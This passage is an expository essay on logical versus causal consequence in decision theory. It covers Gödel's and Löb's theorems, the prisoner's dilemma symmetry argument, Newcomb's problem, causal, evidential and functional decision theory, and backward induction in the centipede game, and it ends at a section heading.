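# Logical and causal consequence in reasoning about rational agents, and Gödel-style limits on knowing one's own decisions

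## Two ways a conclusion can follow, and what Gödel and Löb proved

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Game theory studies the same question when the outcome also depends on other agents' choices. Arguments in both fields include claims about what a rational agent will do. They also include claims about what would have happened if it had done something else, since an agent ordinarily picks an option because the others would have turned out worse. Deduction from a description of the agent can often settle what it will do, but it is a much less reliable guide to what would have happened otherwise. The difficulty grows when the agent does the deducing itself, because its conclusions about its own choice can then affect that choice. Two results in mathematical logic, by Kurt Gödel (1931) and Martin Löb (1955), bear on that situation because they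 limit what a reasoner of a certain kind can prove about its own proofs.

Suppose Ann always picks the larger of two sums of money, and someone offers her either 5 dollars or 10. It follows that she takes the 10, and so does not take the 5. Oddly, it also follows that if Ann takes the 5, she gets a million dollars.

The odd conclusion depends on reading "if" as a material conditional, the standard reading in logic. On that reading, "if A then B" means "not A, or B", so it is true whenever A is false. Because Ann does not take the 5, the sentence about the million is true, and so is "if Ann takes the 5, she gets nothing". The two sentences don't contradict each other, because together they imply only that she doesn't take the 5.

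Taking the 5 would get her 5 dollars. That sentence is a counterfactual conditional, which states what would be the case if something were done or had happened. A false first half is not enough to make it true. Schwarz, in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, sets out a definition used by the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel. "If A were the case, B would be" is true in two situations: B is already the case and would remain so if A were the case, or B is not the case but A would cause it. Ann has no million, and taking the 5 would not cause her to have one, so the counterfactual about the million is false. The definition itself uses "would", so it can't explain counterfactuals to someone who doesn't already understand them, but it makes the truth of the conditional depend on what the act causes and what it leaves unchanged.

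Ann always takes the larger sum, so supposing that she takes the 5 contradicts the example as described, and some part of the description has to change. One could suppose that the offer was different (5 dollars or 3, say). The usual causal reading instead keeps the offer and the past fixed and supposes that Ann takes the 5 anyway. We can't deduce from the premises of the example which change to make.

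### Logical consequence, acts and modelling

A statement is a logical consequence of some premises if it must be true whenever they are true, regardless of who draws the conclusion or what causes what. For example, "Ann takes 10" is a logical consequence of the description of Ann and the offer, and an analyst in another city can derive it without affecting Ann.

There are two kinds of causal consequence. The causal consequences of an act are what doing the act would bring about, with everything the act does not influence held fixed. For example, if Ann takes the 10 dollars, one causal consequence is that she has 10 dollars in her pocket. A causal consequence of modelling is a belief or an act that comes about because the agent represented its situation and reasoned about it. Ann looks at the two sums, works out that 10 is more than 5, and reaches for the 10. Her belief and her reaching both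 happen at a particular time as a result of her thinking, and they might not have happened if she had been distracted.

This last kind is easily confused with logical consequence because theorists so often assume that agents believe whatever follows from what they believe, an assumption called logical omniscience. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show what is wrong with this assumption using a case in which Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson correctly answers a hard logic problem by noon. Watson has never seen the problem, expert logicians need hours to solve it, and noon is seconds away. Then Watson learns that Moriarty has carelessly left the answer on a note within easy reach. The question is whether Watson may look at it.

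Obviously Watson may look at the note, but standard Bayesian decision theory, as people usually apply it, can't account for this. It represents his degrees of belief as a probability function, which assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. The solution to the puzzle is a logical truth, so Watson is assumed to be certain of it from the start. On that assumption, looking at the note takes a little effort and gains him nothing, so it is ruled out by the requirement to maximise expected utility. The correct answer follows from the statement of the puzzle, but the theory assumes that Watson believes it even though he hasn't reasoned his way to it.

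The natural repair, letting Watson's degrees of belief violate the probability axioms, is too permissive. As Elga and Rayo point out, it would also allow him to be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Nor can rationality require an agent with a single set of degrees of belief to respect only the obvious entailments, because a chain of obvious steps can lead to an unobvious conclusion, as in a long proof. Suppose A₁ obviously entails A₂, A₂ obviously entails A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. If q is the agent's confidence, respecting each step means having q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ), and it follows that q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ), even if it isn't obvious that A₁ entails Aₙ.

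Elga and Rayo propose giving an agent several probability functions, each tied to a condition under which the agent has access to certain information. Two crossword solvers can both know how to spell "dreamt", yet only one of them can come up with it when given four blanks followed by MT. Elga and Rayo don't claim this is the only solution, and an account of how beliefs change during reasoning might work as well. Their criticism matters more here than their proposal, because an omniscient agent with a full description of itself would be certain of its choice before it had begun choosing.

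### Expected utility, causal and evidential

That certainty causes trouble for at least one of the two main theories of rational choice. Both rank acts by expected utility, an average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by how likely they are. Write Cr for the agent's credence (degree of belief), U for utility, and Oᵢ for the outcome of act A in state Sᵢ. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives formulas that come to this:

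- Causal decision theory: EU(A) = Σᵢ Cr(Sᵢ) · U(Oᵢ), where the act has no causal influence on which state Sᵢ obtains.
- Evidential decision theory: EU(A) = Σᵢ Cr(Sᵢ / A) · U(Oᵢ), where Cr(Sᵢ / A) is the credence in Sᵢ on the supposition that A is done.

Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would cause, and evidential decision theory ranks them by the outcome one should expect on learning that one has done them. The standard case in which they disagree is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds £1000. A blue box holds £1,000,000 if a very good predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the blue box, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take both. If the agent is 95 per cent confident that the prediction is correct, the evidential value of taking only the blue box is 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and that of taking both is 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1000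 = 51,000. Causal decision theory treats the contents of the blue box as fixed, with some probability p of being £1,000,000, so taking both is worth exactly £1000 more whatever p is. Philosophers have argued about the problem for over fifty years without agreeing.

Now suppose the agent is already certain what it will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the usual definition of the conditional probability of S given A as P(S & A) divided by P(A), provided P(A) is not zero. If Ann is certain she will take the 10, her probability for taking the 5 is zero, so the ratio is undefined and the evidential formula assigns no value to the 5. A causal theorist can avoid the division by using Sobel's conditional and weighting each possible outcome by the credence that it would come about if A were done. The theory then needs an account of counterfactuals, or at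 least of causal influence. Defenders of evidential decision theory count it as an advantage that their theory uses conditional probability, which is much better understood than either.

### Formal systems and the diagonal lemma

One way to drop logical omniscience while keeping logic is to consider an agent that believes only what it has found a proof of. Finding a proof takes steps, so the agent's beliefs are consequences of its modelling. We can also ask exactly what such an agent could ever find out about itself, and Gödel's work bears on this question.

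A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that an algorithm must be able to decide whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule, so an algorithm can also check any purported proof. A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if for every sentence of its language it proves either the sentence or its negation. The standard example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms cover zero, "plus one", addition, multiplication and induction.

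PA is about whole numbers, so Gödel coded sentences and proofs as numbers to let PA express statements about them. Each symbol gets a number, and a string of symbols is coded as a single number, for instance by using the symbol numbers as exponents of successive primes. If "0" has number 1 and "=" has number 2, then "0=0" has the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. A proof is a sequence of sentences, so it can be coded too. "x is the code of a proof of the sentence with code y" is then a relation between two numbers, and because checking proofs is mechanical, PA can prove or disprove every particular instance of it. "The sentence with code y is provable" becomes "there is a number x that codes a proof of the sentence with code y". Logicians write □A for the statement, in this coded form, that A is provable.

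If PA proves A, it also proves □A, because some number codes the proof and PA can check that number. But if PA does not prove A, it cannot in general prove that no number codes a proof of A.

The diagonal lemma provides the remaining ingredient, self-reference. For any property of numbers C(x) that the language can express, there is a sentence B such that PA proves B ↔ C(⌜B⌝), where ↔ means "if and only if" and ⌜B⌝ is the code of B. To build B, let d be the function that takes the code n of a formula with one free variable and returns the code of the sentence made by writing the number n in place of the variable. This is a mechanical operation on codes, so PA can express it. Let F(x) be the formula C(d(x)), let f be its code, and let B be F(f), that is, C(d(f)). By the definition of d, the number d(f) is the code of F with f written in, which is B. So B is equivalent to the claim that B's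 own code has property C.

The lemma makes B and the statement "B has property C" provably equivalent in truth value, but it doesn't give them the same meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incompleteness therefore advises some caution about the common reading of B as "I have property C". The proofs below need only the equivalence.

### The first incompleteness theorem

Applying the lemma to "is not provable" gives a sentence G for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, it would also prove □G, because the proof can be checked within PA. But by the equivalence it would also prove ¬□G, and so it would be inconsistent. Hence if PA is consistent, it does not prove G.

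Suppose instead that PA proved ¬G. By the equivalence it would then prove □G, the statement that some number codes a proof of G. No number does, because a consistent system that proves ¬G can't prove G. PA would therefore prove a false existence claim, but it could do that and still be consistent, so the argument needs the slightly stronger assumption that PA proves no false existence claims of this simple kind. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency alone is enough.

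That is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. For any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, there is a sentence in its language that the system can neither prove nor refute. If PA is consistent, G is also true, because G is equivalent to the statement that PA doesn't prove G, and PA doesn't prove it.

### Löb's theorem and the second incompleteness theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite sentence, the one equivalent to its own provability. Is it provable? Nothing in the argument about G settles this. Löb's answer three years later used three properties of □, now standard under the name of the provability conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists them in this order, for all sentences A and B:

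1. If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
2. PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
3. PA proves □A → □□A.

Condition 1 is the verification of proofs described above. Condition 2 holds because a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A combine into a proof of B. Condition 3 is condition 1 again, carried out inside PA. None of them amounts to the soundness claim □A → A, "if A is provable, then A". Löb showed that PA proves this claim only when PA already proves A, though it would be natural to expect a proof for every A.

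Löb's theorem: if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.

The proof begins by applying the diagonal lemma to the property "if the sentence with this code is provable, then A". PA proves each line below.

1. □A → A. This is the assumption.
2. L ↔ (□L → A). The diagonal lemma supplies such a sentence L.
3. □(L → (□L → A)), from the left-to-right half of line 2 by condition 1.
4. □L → □(□L → A), from line 3 by condition 2.
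5. □L → (□□L → □A), from line 4 by condition 2 again.
6. □L → □□L, by condition 3.
7. □L → □A, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □L → A, from lines 7 and 1.
9. L, from line 8 and the right-to-left half of line 2.
10. □L, from line 9 by condition 1.
11. A, from lines 10 and 8.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 8. By line 7, we have shown that for any sentence A, true or false, if L is provable, so is A. The assumption then lets us replace "A is provable" with "A", which makes line 8 exactly the right-hand side of L's definition. So L is provable, and therefore A is too.

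Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. If PA proves H ↔ □H, then it proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem it proves H.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Let ⊥ stand for a falsehood, such as 0 = 1. PA is consistent exactly if it does not prove ⊥, so the statement of its consistency is ¬□⊥. In ordinary logic "not X" is equivalent to "if X, then ⊥", so ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If PA proves this, then by Löb's theorem, with ⊥ for A, PA also proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

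### What the theorems require, and self-knowledge

The theorems apply to many systems besides PA, but only under three conditions. First, an algorithm must be able to recognise the system's axioms. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic is consistent and complete, but it fails this condition because no algorithm lists it. Second, the system must contain enough arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory without induction, is enough for the first theorem, while the standard proofs of the second need somewhat more. Many interesting theories contain too little arithmetic, and some of these are complete, including arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, the elementary theory of the real numbers, and Euclidean geometry in its usual first-order form. Third, the system must be consistent, because an inconsistent one proves everything, including its own consistency.

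The second theorem also depends on how one expresses provability. Rosser counted a proof of a sentence only if no proof of its negation has a smaller code. In a consistent system, this definition gives the same theorems as the ordinary one. Yet if "consistent" means that ⊥ has no proof in Rosser's sense, the system can prove that it is consistent. The argument above doesn't apply here because it needs all the provability conditions, and Rosser's definition violates at least one.

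The theorems concern derivability in one fixed system, so they don't by themselves show that nobody can fully know their own mind. Another system may prove what that one leaves open. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA using a form of induction that goes beyond PA's own. Provability also differs from knowledge. Whatever someone knows is true, and most logics of knowledge take "if A is known, then A" as a basic principle, whereas Löb's theorem rules out the corresponding principle for provability in all but the trivial instances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on provability logic calls it misguided to combine the two notions in one system. Whether a reasoner can rationally believe that its own reasoning is reliable is a separate, harder question.

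A better-known argument runs in the other direction. J. R. Lucas (1961), and later Roger Penrose, claimed that a human mind can see the truth of any given machine's Gödel sentence and so cannot be a machine. The standard reply, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, is that the theorem shows only that if the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. To know that the sentence is true, a person would also have to be able to tell whether any such machine is consistent, and there is little reason to think anyone can. Paul Benacerraf (1967) drew a more modest conclusion, that a person might well be a Turing machine (an idealised computer) without being able to find out which one. That is a kind of limit on self-knowledge, but it concerns identifying one's own complete program and has no direct bearing on whether one can know what one is about to do.

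If an agent's particular choice is the output of a computation that halts, the run is a finite list of steps, and even Robinson arithmetic proves its output. Ann's comparison of 5 with 10 is such a computation, so Gödel's theorems don't prevent a proof that she takes the 10.

Löb's theorem can guarantee that a proof exists even when the outcome seems open. Suppose a machine searches through all the proofs of PA, one after another, and raises a flag if it finds a proof that it will do so. If there is no such proof, it searches forever. PA can prove from the machine's design that if "the flag goes up" is provable in PA, then the flag goes up. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the flag goes up, so the machine eventually finds a proof and raises the flag. An outside analyst can derive the same conclusion from the design alone, but only the machine's discovery of the proof causes the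 flag to rise.

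## Two identical players in a prisoner's dilemma

Alice and Sue must each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. They play once, each cares only about her own payoff, and both know the payoffs in this table, which lists Alice's payoff first.

| | Sue cooperates | Sue defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Alice defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma. If Sue cooperates, Alice gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Sue defects, Alice gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting leaves Alice one unit better off whatever Sue does, so it dominates cooperating. The same is true for Sue. Yet if both defect, each gets 1, whereas each would get 2 if both cooperated.

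### The symmetry argument

In the 1960s the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued that two rational players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate after all. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, quote a later version by Howard, which comes to this:

1. Alice and Sue are both completely rational, and each knows this about the other.
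2. They face the same problem, so they will reach the same answer, as two good students do with the same sum.
3. The outcome is therefore (2, 2) or (1, 1).
4. If Alice cooperates, Sue will cooperate, and Alice gets 2. If Alice defects, Sue will defect, and Alice gets 1.
5. So Alice should cooperate.

Douglas Hofstadter called this way of reasoning "superrationality", and thought it enough for the players to know that they have similar mental abilities.

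Line 3 is a logical consequence of the lines before it, provided that rationality picks out a single choice in this game. Gaifman (1999) remarks in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* that one can doubt this. Even if we grant it, line 4 is a problem because it moves from "we choose alike" to "if I cooperate, Sue will".

Line 4 follows from line 3 if it is read as a material conditional. But suppose that rational players defect. Then "if Alice cooperates, Sue cooperates" is true only because Alice doesn't cooperate, and "if Alice cooperates, Sue defects" is true for the same reason. Ann's imaginary million dollars came from the same kind of conditional. To compare her options, Alice needs to know what she would get from each, including the one she won't take, and that doesn't follow from line 3.

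Line 4 needs a further premise if we read it as a counterfactual. To suppose that Alice chooses differently, we could hold Sue's choice fixed and give up the assumption that the two choose alike, or we could keep that assumption and let Sue's choice change with Alice's. Sobel's causal definition requires holding Sue's choice fixed, because nothing Alice does in her room affects what Sue does in hers. Half of line 4 is then false, because if both players in fact defect, Sue would still have defected had Alice cooperated.

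An outside analyst who knows that Alice and Sue reason identically may derive that their choices match, and by working through their reasoning may also derive which choice they make. Alice's modelling leads her to expect a match, and then to act. Defecting instead of cooperating would cause her to gain 1 and Sue to lose 2, but it would not change Sue's choice.

The economist Ken Binmore, whom Barasz and colleagues also quote, objects to the assumption that both players reason alike. He compares a player who considers only opponents who reason as he does to a bridge expert who keeps losing and explains that he would have won if the others had also played correctly. Binmore thinks rational play includes being able to exploit an opponent's mistakes. His objection also applies to the students and their sum. If cooperating is the correct answer, then "if Alice defects" describes a mistake, and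 line 4 has Sue making the same one. Two good students will both get the right total, but if one makes a mistake, we wouldn't expect the other to make the same mistake.

Gaifman also objects that if the argument convinces Alice, it convinces Sue too, so Alice can conclude that Sue will cooperate. But then Alice does better by defecting, which gets her a payoff of 3 instead of 2. The argument undermines itself because it uses facts about what Alice will choose as reasons for her choice, and Gaifman rules out such reasoning on general grounds.

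### Does Gödel's theorem apply here?

The online essay *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* defends the symmetry argument but identifies a difficulty in the argument's first step. If Alice knows how Sue reasons, she knows what Sue will choose, and so she knows her own choice before making it. The essay considers two players who both follow the rule "cooperate if I predict that the other will defect, and defect if I predict that she will cooperate". It concludes that perfect rationality is an incoherent assumption, citing Gödel's theorem and the halting problem (no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will stop).

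The rule leads to a contradiction if the players are identical and predict correctly, because each then cooperates if and only if she defects. But this shows only that identical players cannot follow that rule and also predict each other correctly. The contradiction does not involve an incompleteness theorem, and it does not arise for players who just compare payoffs. Their calculation halts, as Ann's did, so Gödel's theorem does not prevent Alice from working out what she will do.

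The essay then replaces perfect players with ones of great but limited computing power, and claims that the symmetry argument still works. It may, but line 4 has the same gap as before.

### Beliefs that would make cooperation rational

Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* starts from a permissive definition, on which a choice is rational if it is optimal given the agent's preferences and beliefs. In this sense, people who sell their homes because they believe the world is about to end can be rational, and so can Alice if she cooperates because she believes line 4. Anyone who calls her irrational has to find fault with that belief.

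The usual objection is that Alice violates independence, which requires her beliefs about Sue's choice to stay the same when she supposes that she herself chooses differently. Alice violates it if she expects both of them to cooperate but thinks that if she were to defect, Sue would defect too. Many game theorists assume independence without stating it. Robert Aumann, for example, defines a rational choice by comparing a player's options while holding her beliefs about the others fixed, so cooperation here can never count as rational under his definition.

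Whether Alice's choice is rational depends on what she believes about its effects, even if she is wrong. Bonanno imagines that the other player is a computer that receives Alice's choice and copies it. Cooperating would then cause the other player to cooperate, and give Alice a better outcome than defecting. But if Alice doesn't know this and expects the other player to defect regardless, it is rational for her to defect.

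Bonanno thinks a rational player need not accept independence, and borrows an example from Aumann. Someone playing against two opponents knows that both went to the same business school, but not what the school teaches. She can reasonably expect them to act alike, though neither influences the other. Bonanno concludes that Alice's belief may be far-fetched but is not necessarily irrational.

The example supports only part of what Alice needs. The player who knows about the business school is predicting two other people, so learning what one of them had done would change what she expects of the other. Alice, however, is choosing one of the two acts herself. A person can expect the two acts to match without believing that one influences the other, but this leaves open whether Alice should base her choice on that expectation.

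### Newcomb's problem with a 99 per cent predictor

Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about that question, and Newcomb's problem poses it in a purer form. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that each player in a prisoner's dilemma faces a Newcomb problem. The predictor takes Sue's place, and her cooperating corresponds to the predictor having put the million in the blue box. The other player's defecting corresponds to taking the extra thousand from the transparent box as well. Taking both boxes dominates taking one, just as defecting dominates cooperating.

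Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two. The evidential values are:

- blue box only: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The predictor's accuracy affects the causal values only by affecting the agent's credence that the blue box is full, and that credence depends on what the agent expects to do.

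| What the agent expects to do | Credence that the blue box is full | Causal value of blue box only | Causal value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the blue box | 0.99 | 990,000 | 991,000 |
| Either, with equal probability | 0.50 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| Take both | 0.01 | 10,000 | 11,000 |

Causal decision theory compares the two values within a row, so taking both is always better by 1,000. Evidential decision theory compares 990,000 in the top row with 11,000 in the bottom row, because supposing a different act also changes the expected contents of the box.

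Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes the difference precise with structural equations, which describe how each variable depends on its causes. To find what an act would cause, one replaces the equation that determines the act with a chosen value and keeps the other equations. In the game with Sue, one replaces the equation for Alice's choice and keeps the one for Sue's, so Sue's choice does not change. The evidential calculation keeps every equation and averages over the cases in which the act occurs.

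At 99 per cent confidence that Alice and Sue will choose alike, the evidential calculation gives cooperating an expected value of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 and defecting 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02. Cooperating has the higher expected value when confidence is above 75 per cent, and the online essay gives the same threshold for equivalent payoffs in years of prison. In Newcomb's problem, an accuracy of just over 50.05 per cent is enough to favour taking only the one box, because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

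The 99 per cent must also be the agent's own probability, given everything she knows. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, shows how this can fail, using a story by other authors in which a predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is one, and she knows that nearly all of them take both boxes, so before choosing she can infer that the predictor left the blue box empty. Taking one box would then not be good evidence that the blue box contains a million, and both theories recommend taking both boxes.

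### How alike the players have to be

Lewis, who himself favoured defecting, thought that mild similarity between the players would give a correlation strong enough for evidential decision theory to recommend cooperating, at least with stakes like Newcomb's. Gaifman replies that Lewis confuses similarity with correlation. Two identical coins tossed in separate rooms will land heads about equally often over many rounds, but a head in one room is no evidence of a head in the other. Gaifman thinks that it would take very strong evidence to establish even the tiny correlation Lewis needs, and that making the players exact duplicates would not help.

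This is right about coins whose odds we already know, but Neal considers players drawn from a population in which an unknown fraction cooperates. Alice's own decision is a small piece of evidence about that fraction, and so about Sue. Suppose Alice's prior knowledge is equivalent to having watched *a* people cooperate and *a* people defect. Her probability that Sue cooperates is (*a* + 1)/(2*a* + 1) if she cooperates, and *a*/(2*a* + 1) if she defects. With a million and a thousand at stake, evidential decision theory recommends cooperating until she has the equivalent of about a thousand earlier observations. If she already knows each person's chance of cooperating, the correlation disappears, as with Gaifman's coins.

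The result is different for the payoffs of 2 and 1. If *a* is 1, Alice's probability that Sue cooperates is 2/3 when she cooperates and 1/3 when she defects. Cooperating is worth 4/3 and defecting 5/3, so even evidential decision theory recommends defecting. A general resemblance between two people is therefore not enough for the symmetry argument in this game. But exact copies that follow a deterministic procedure on the same input always make the same choice. The comparison with coins fails for them, because a coin's make-up doesn't determine how it lands.

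Neal accepts that the two theories conflict here and sides with the causal one. He imagines pairs drawn at random from a single population playing the game. The cooperators end up a thousand worse off on average than the defectors. Cooperators do better only if there are several groups, some more cooperative than others, and each person plays someone from her own group. Neal says that even then, nobody chooses her group.

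Gaifman agrees with causal decision theory less than his treatment of Alice and Sue suggests. He would defect in their game because he has no evidence that their choices are correlated, but in Newcomb's problem he would take one box. He imagines a player who has played many rounds and watched others play, and has nearly always seen that the box is full when a player takes only that box and empty when a player takes both. People who take two boxes complain that the game rewards irrationality. Gaifman answers that they can take one box. He compares a player who still takes both to a gambler who has seen a coin land tails 90 times in 100 and still bets on heads at even odds.

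The comparison isn't quite fair, because the gambler ignores the evidence about the coin, whereas a causal decision theorist accepts that the boxes match the choices and denies only that choosing affects the boxes. More rounds of the same kind won't settle that dispute unless they persuade the player that the choice has some influence.

### Spohn on deciding early

The match between prediction and choice still needs an explanation. If neither causes the other, something earlier probably caused both. Spohn (2012), who had favoured taking two boxes since 1976, uses this idea in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* to argue for taking one box within causal decision theory. He distinguishes the act of taking the boxes from the decision that causes it.

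In Ellery Eells's earlier causal diagram, some unknown factor influences both the prediction and the decision, and the decision causes the act. An agent who is aware of her own decision then learns nothing more about the prediction from her act, so she should take both boxes. Spohn suggests instead that the decision causes both the act and the prediction. Deciding to take one box would then cause the predictor to fill it, so ordinary causal reasoning favours that decision.

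Spohn finds this easier to see in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers $10,000 to someone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make them sick for a few hours. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the reward doesn't depend on whether they drink. By noon there will be no reason to drink, so it seems impossible to form the intention sincerely. Spohn answers that the person should decide before midnight and not reopen the question. The early decision then causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking.

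In Newcomb's problem, though, the agent may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them, so Spohn has to say that she was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account, but points out that people have many beliefs they have never considered, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion. If the agent could still choose either option after the prediction, her decision came too late to cause the prediction. Otherwise, something in her had already determined her choice, but it seems closer to a disposition than to a decision.

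Spohn's diagram also doesn't apply directly to Alice and Sue, because nobody examines Alice's decision and passes the result to Sue. Bonanno reports that, for games, Spohn assumes the players' decision situations have a joint cause and therefore counts mutual cooperation as an equilibrium. If Sue is just as rational as Alice but reaches her choice differently, there may be no joint cause of the right kind, and Alice would then have no reason to expect their choices to match.

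### Choosing the output of a shared computation

A more radical defence of cooperation says that one should choose as if controlling the logical output of one's own decision algorithm. Yudkowsky presents a family of theories with this principle in *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*. If Alice and Sue run the same algorithm on the same input, a single mathematical fact, what that algorithm returns, determines both choices. The choices are therefore logically dependent, although neither causes the other. Alice should cooperate, because each player would get 2 if the algorithm returned "cooperate" and 1 if it returned "defect".

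Functional decision theory, one member of the family, has an expected-utility formula. Let Q be the agent's whole decision algorithm, and let a policy π assign an act to everything the agent might observe. The agent adopts the policy with the highest value of

Σᵢ U(Oᵢ) · P(⌜Q = π⌝ ▹ Oᵢ),

where the last factor is the probability of outcome Oᵢ on the supposition that Q, as a matter of logic, outputs π. In Newcomb's problem the predictor's forecast and the agent's later act both depend on Q's output. Causal decision theory changes the later act and leaves the forecast alone. Functional decision theory changes Q's output, so the forecast changes too, and taking one box comes out better.

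This gives a sense in which line 4 of the symmetry argument is true, since Alice and Sue would both cooperate if the algorithm they share returned "cooperate". Each player's reasoning still causes only her own act. The two theories disagree about whether Alice should evaluate her options by supposing a different act or a different output from the algorithm.

Causal decision theorists accuse evidential agents of "managing the news", or choosing acts because they are good signs. Yudkowsky argues that functional decision theory avoids this, and gives the example of a letter to a landlord. An honest and very good predictor of people writes that exactly one of two things is true: the landlord's building has termites, which would cost $1,000,000 to fix, or the writer predicted that the landlord would send $1,000 on receiving the letter. An evidential agent pays, because paying is a sign that there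 are no termites. A functional agent refuses, because the output of its algorithm affects whether the letter arrives but not whether the building has termites.

Its most serious difficulty is that the formula requires supposing that Q returns an output it may not in fact return. If Q returns "cooperate", it is mathematically false that Q returns "defect", and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. We therefore need some other account of what would be true if Q had a different output. Yudkowsky admits that no general method exists. One partial method adds the output as an extra node in a causal diagram, but it may be unable to handle anything more complicated than the same algorithm running in two places. Another relies on formal proofs and gives wrong results in some odd cases.

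He replies that causal decision theorists have often taken their own counterfactuals for granted too, and that when they do, functional decision theory is no more informal than their theory. This is a fair reply to causal theorists who rely on intuition, but a weaker one to Sjölander's version, which gives a definite procedure once someone has supplied the equations. There is no comparable procedure for working out which other facts depend on Q's output.

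Suppose Sue is rational but decides by dominance, using an algorithm unrelated to Alice's. She defects whatever Alice's algorithm returns, so under functional decision theory Alice should defect too, and get 1 instead of 0. If Sue's algorithm is neither a copy of Alice's nor unrelated to it, Alice needs to know how far Sue's output would have changed with hers, and the theory can't yet compute this in general. Calling both players "rational" doesn't help, since people who disagree about decision theory all use the word for their own views. It also isn't enough for Sue to announce that she follows functional decision theory. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* concedes that someone could say so in order to be trusted and then defect. The similarity between the players has to be common knowledge. When two programs can read each other's code, each can sometimes prove that the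 other will cooperate.

Recent work also challenges the motivation for the theory. Its defenders often point out that agents who take one box end up rich. Sjölander complains that writers on all sides say a theory gets a case right without stating how they measure performance. He proposes comparing how a population would do if everyone in it had to follow a given theory. For Alice and Sue, the choice of measure determines which choice does better. A population in which everyone cooperates does better than one in which everyone defects, with 2 each instead of 1. But if we vary only one player's choice and hold the others fixed, defecting earns that player one unit more.

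Neal argues that causal decision theory already gives the right answer in every version of Newcomb's problem. Where the predictor relies on statistics about people, he thinks one should take both boxes. He holds that near-perfect prediction of a human being would require simulating the person's thoughts, and that on a functionalist view of the mind (roughly, that the right processes suffice for consciousness) the simulation would be conscious too. An agent facing the boxes then can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the box. If the two possibilities are equally likely, taking one box has an expected causal benefit of 500,000, while taking both has an expected benefit of 500 from the extra thousand. This calculation assumes that the simulated person cares about what the original receives.

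If Neal is right, nobody needs functional decision theory to justify taking one box from a near-perfect predictor. A defender of functional decision theory can answer that his argument covers human beings, but a predictor may be able to deduce what a simple program will do without running it or creating a second mind. In that case, causal decision theory again recommends taking both boxes, while functional decision theory still recommends taking one.

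## Backward induction in the centipede game

Alice and Sue each move once, without seeing the other's move. When players take turns, each can draw conclusions from the other's earlier moves, so what would happen after an unexpected move depends partly on how the other player would interpret it. Game theorists have argued about this mostly over the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in the early 1980s.

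Ann and Bob take turns, starting with Ann. Whoever has the move can stop the game or continue. Both know the payoffs and see every move, and each cares only about their own payoff. The four-move version in Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, has these payoffs:

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
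| Bob stops at move 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody stops | 6 | 5 |

Backward induction solves such a game by starting from the end:

1. At move 4, Bob gets 6 by stopping and 5 by continuing, so he stops.
2. At move 3, Ann gets 4 by stopping. If she continues, Bob stops at move 4 and she gets 3. So she stops.
3. At move 2, Bob gets 4 by stopping. If he continues, Ann stops at move 3 and he gets 3. So he stops.
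4. At move 1, Ann gets 2 by stopping. If she continues, Bob stops at move 2 and she gets 1. So she stops.

The game ends at once, with 2 for Ann and 1 for Bob, although they would have got 6 and 5 if neither had ever stopped. As in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both could have done better, but here stopping does not dominate continuing. If Ann expected Bob to continue at move 2, she would do better to continue at move 1 and collect 4 by stopping at move 3.

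### What Bob would think if Ann continued

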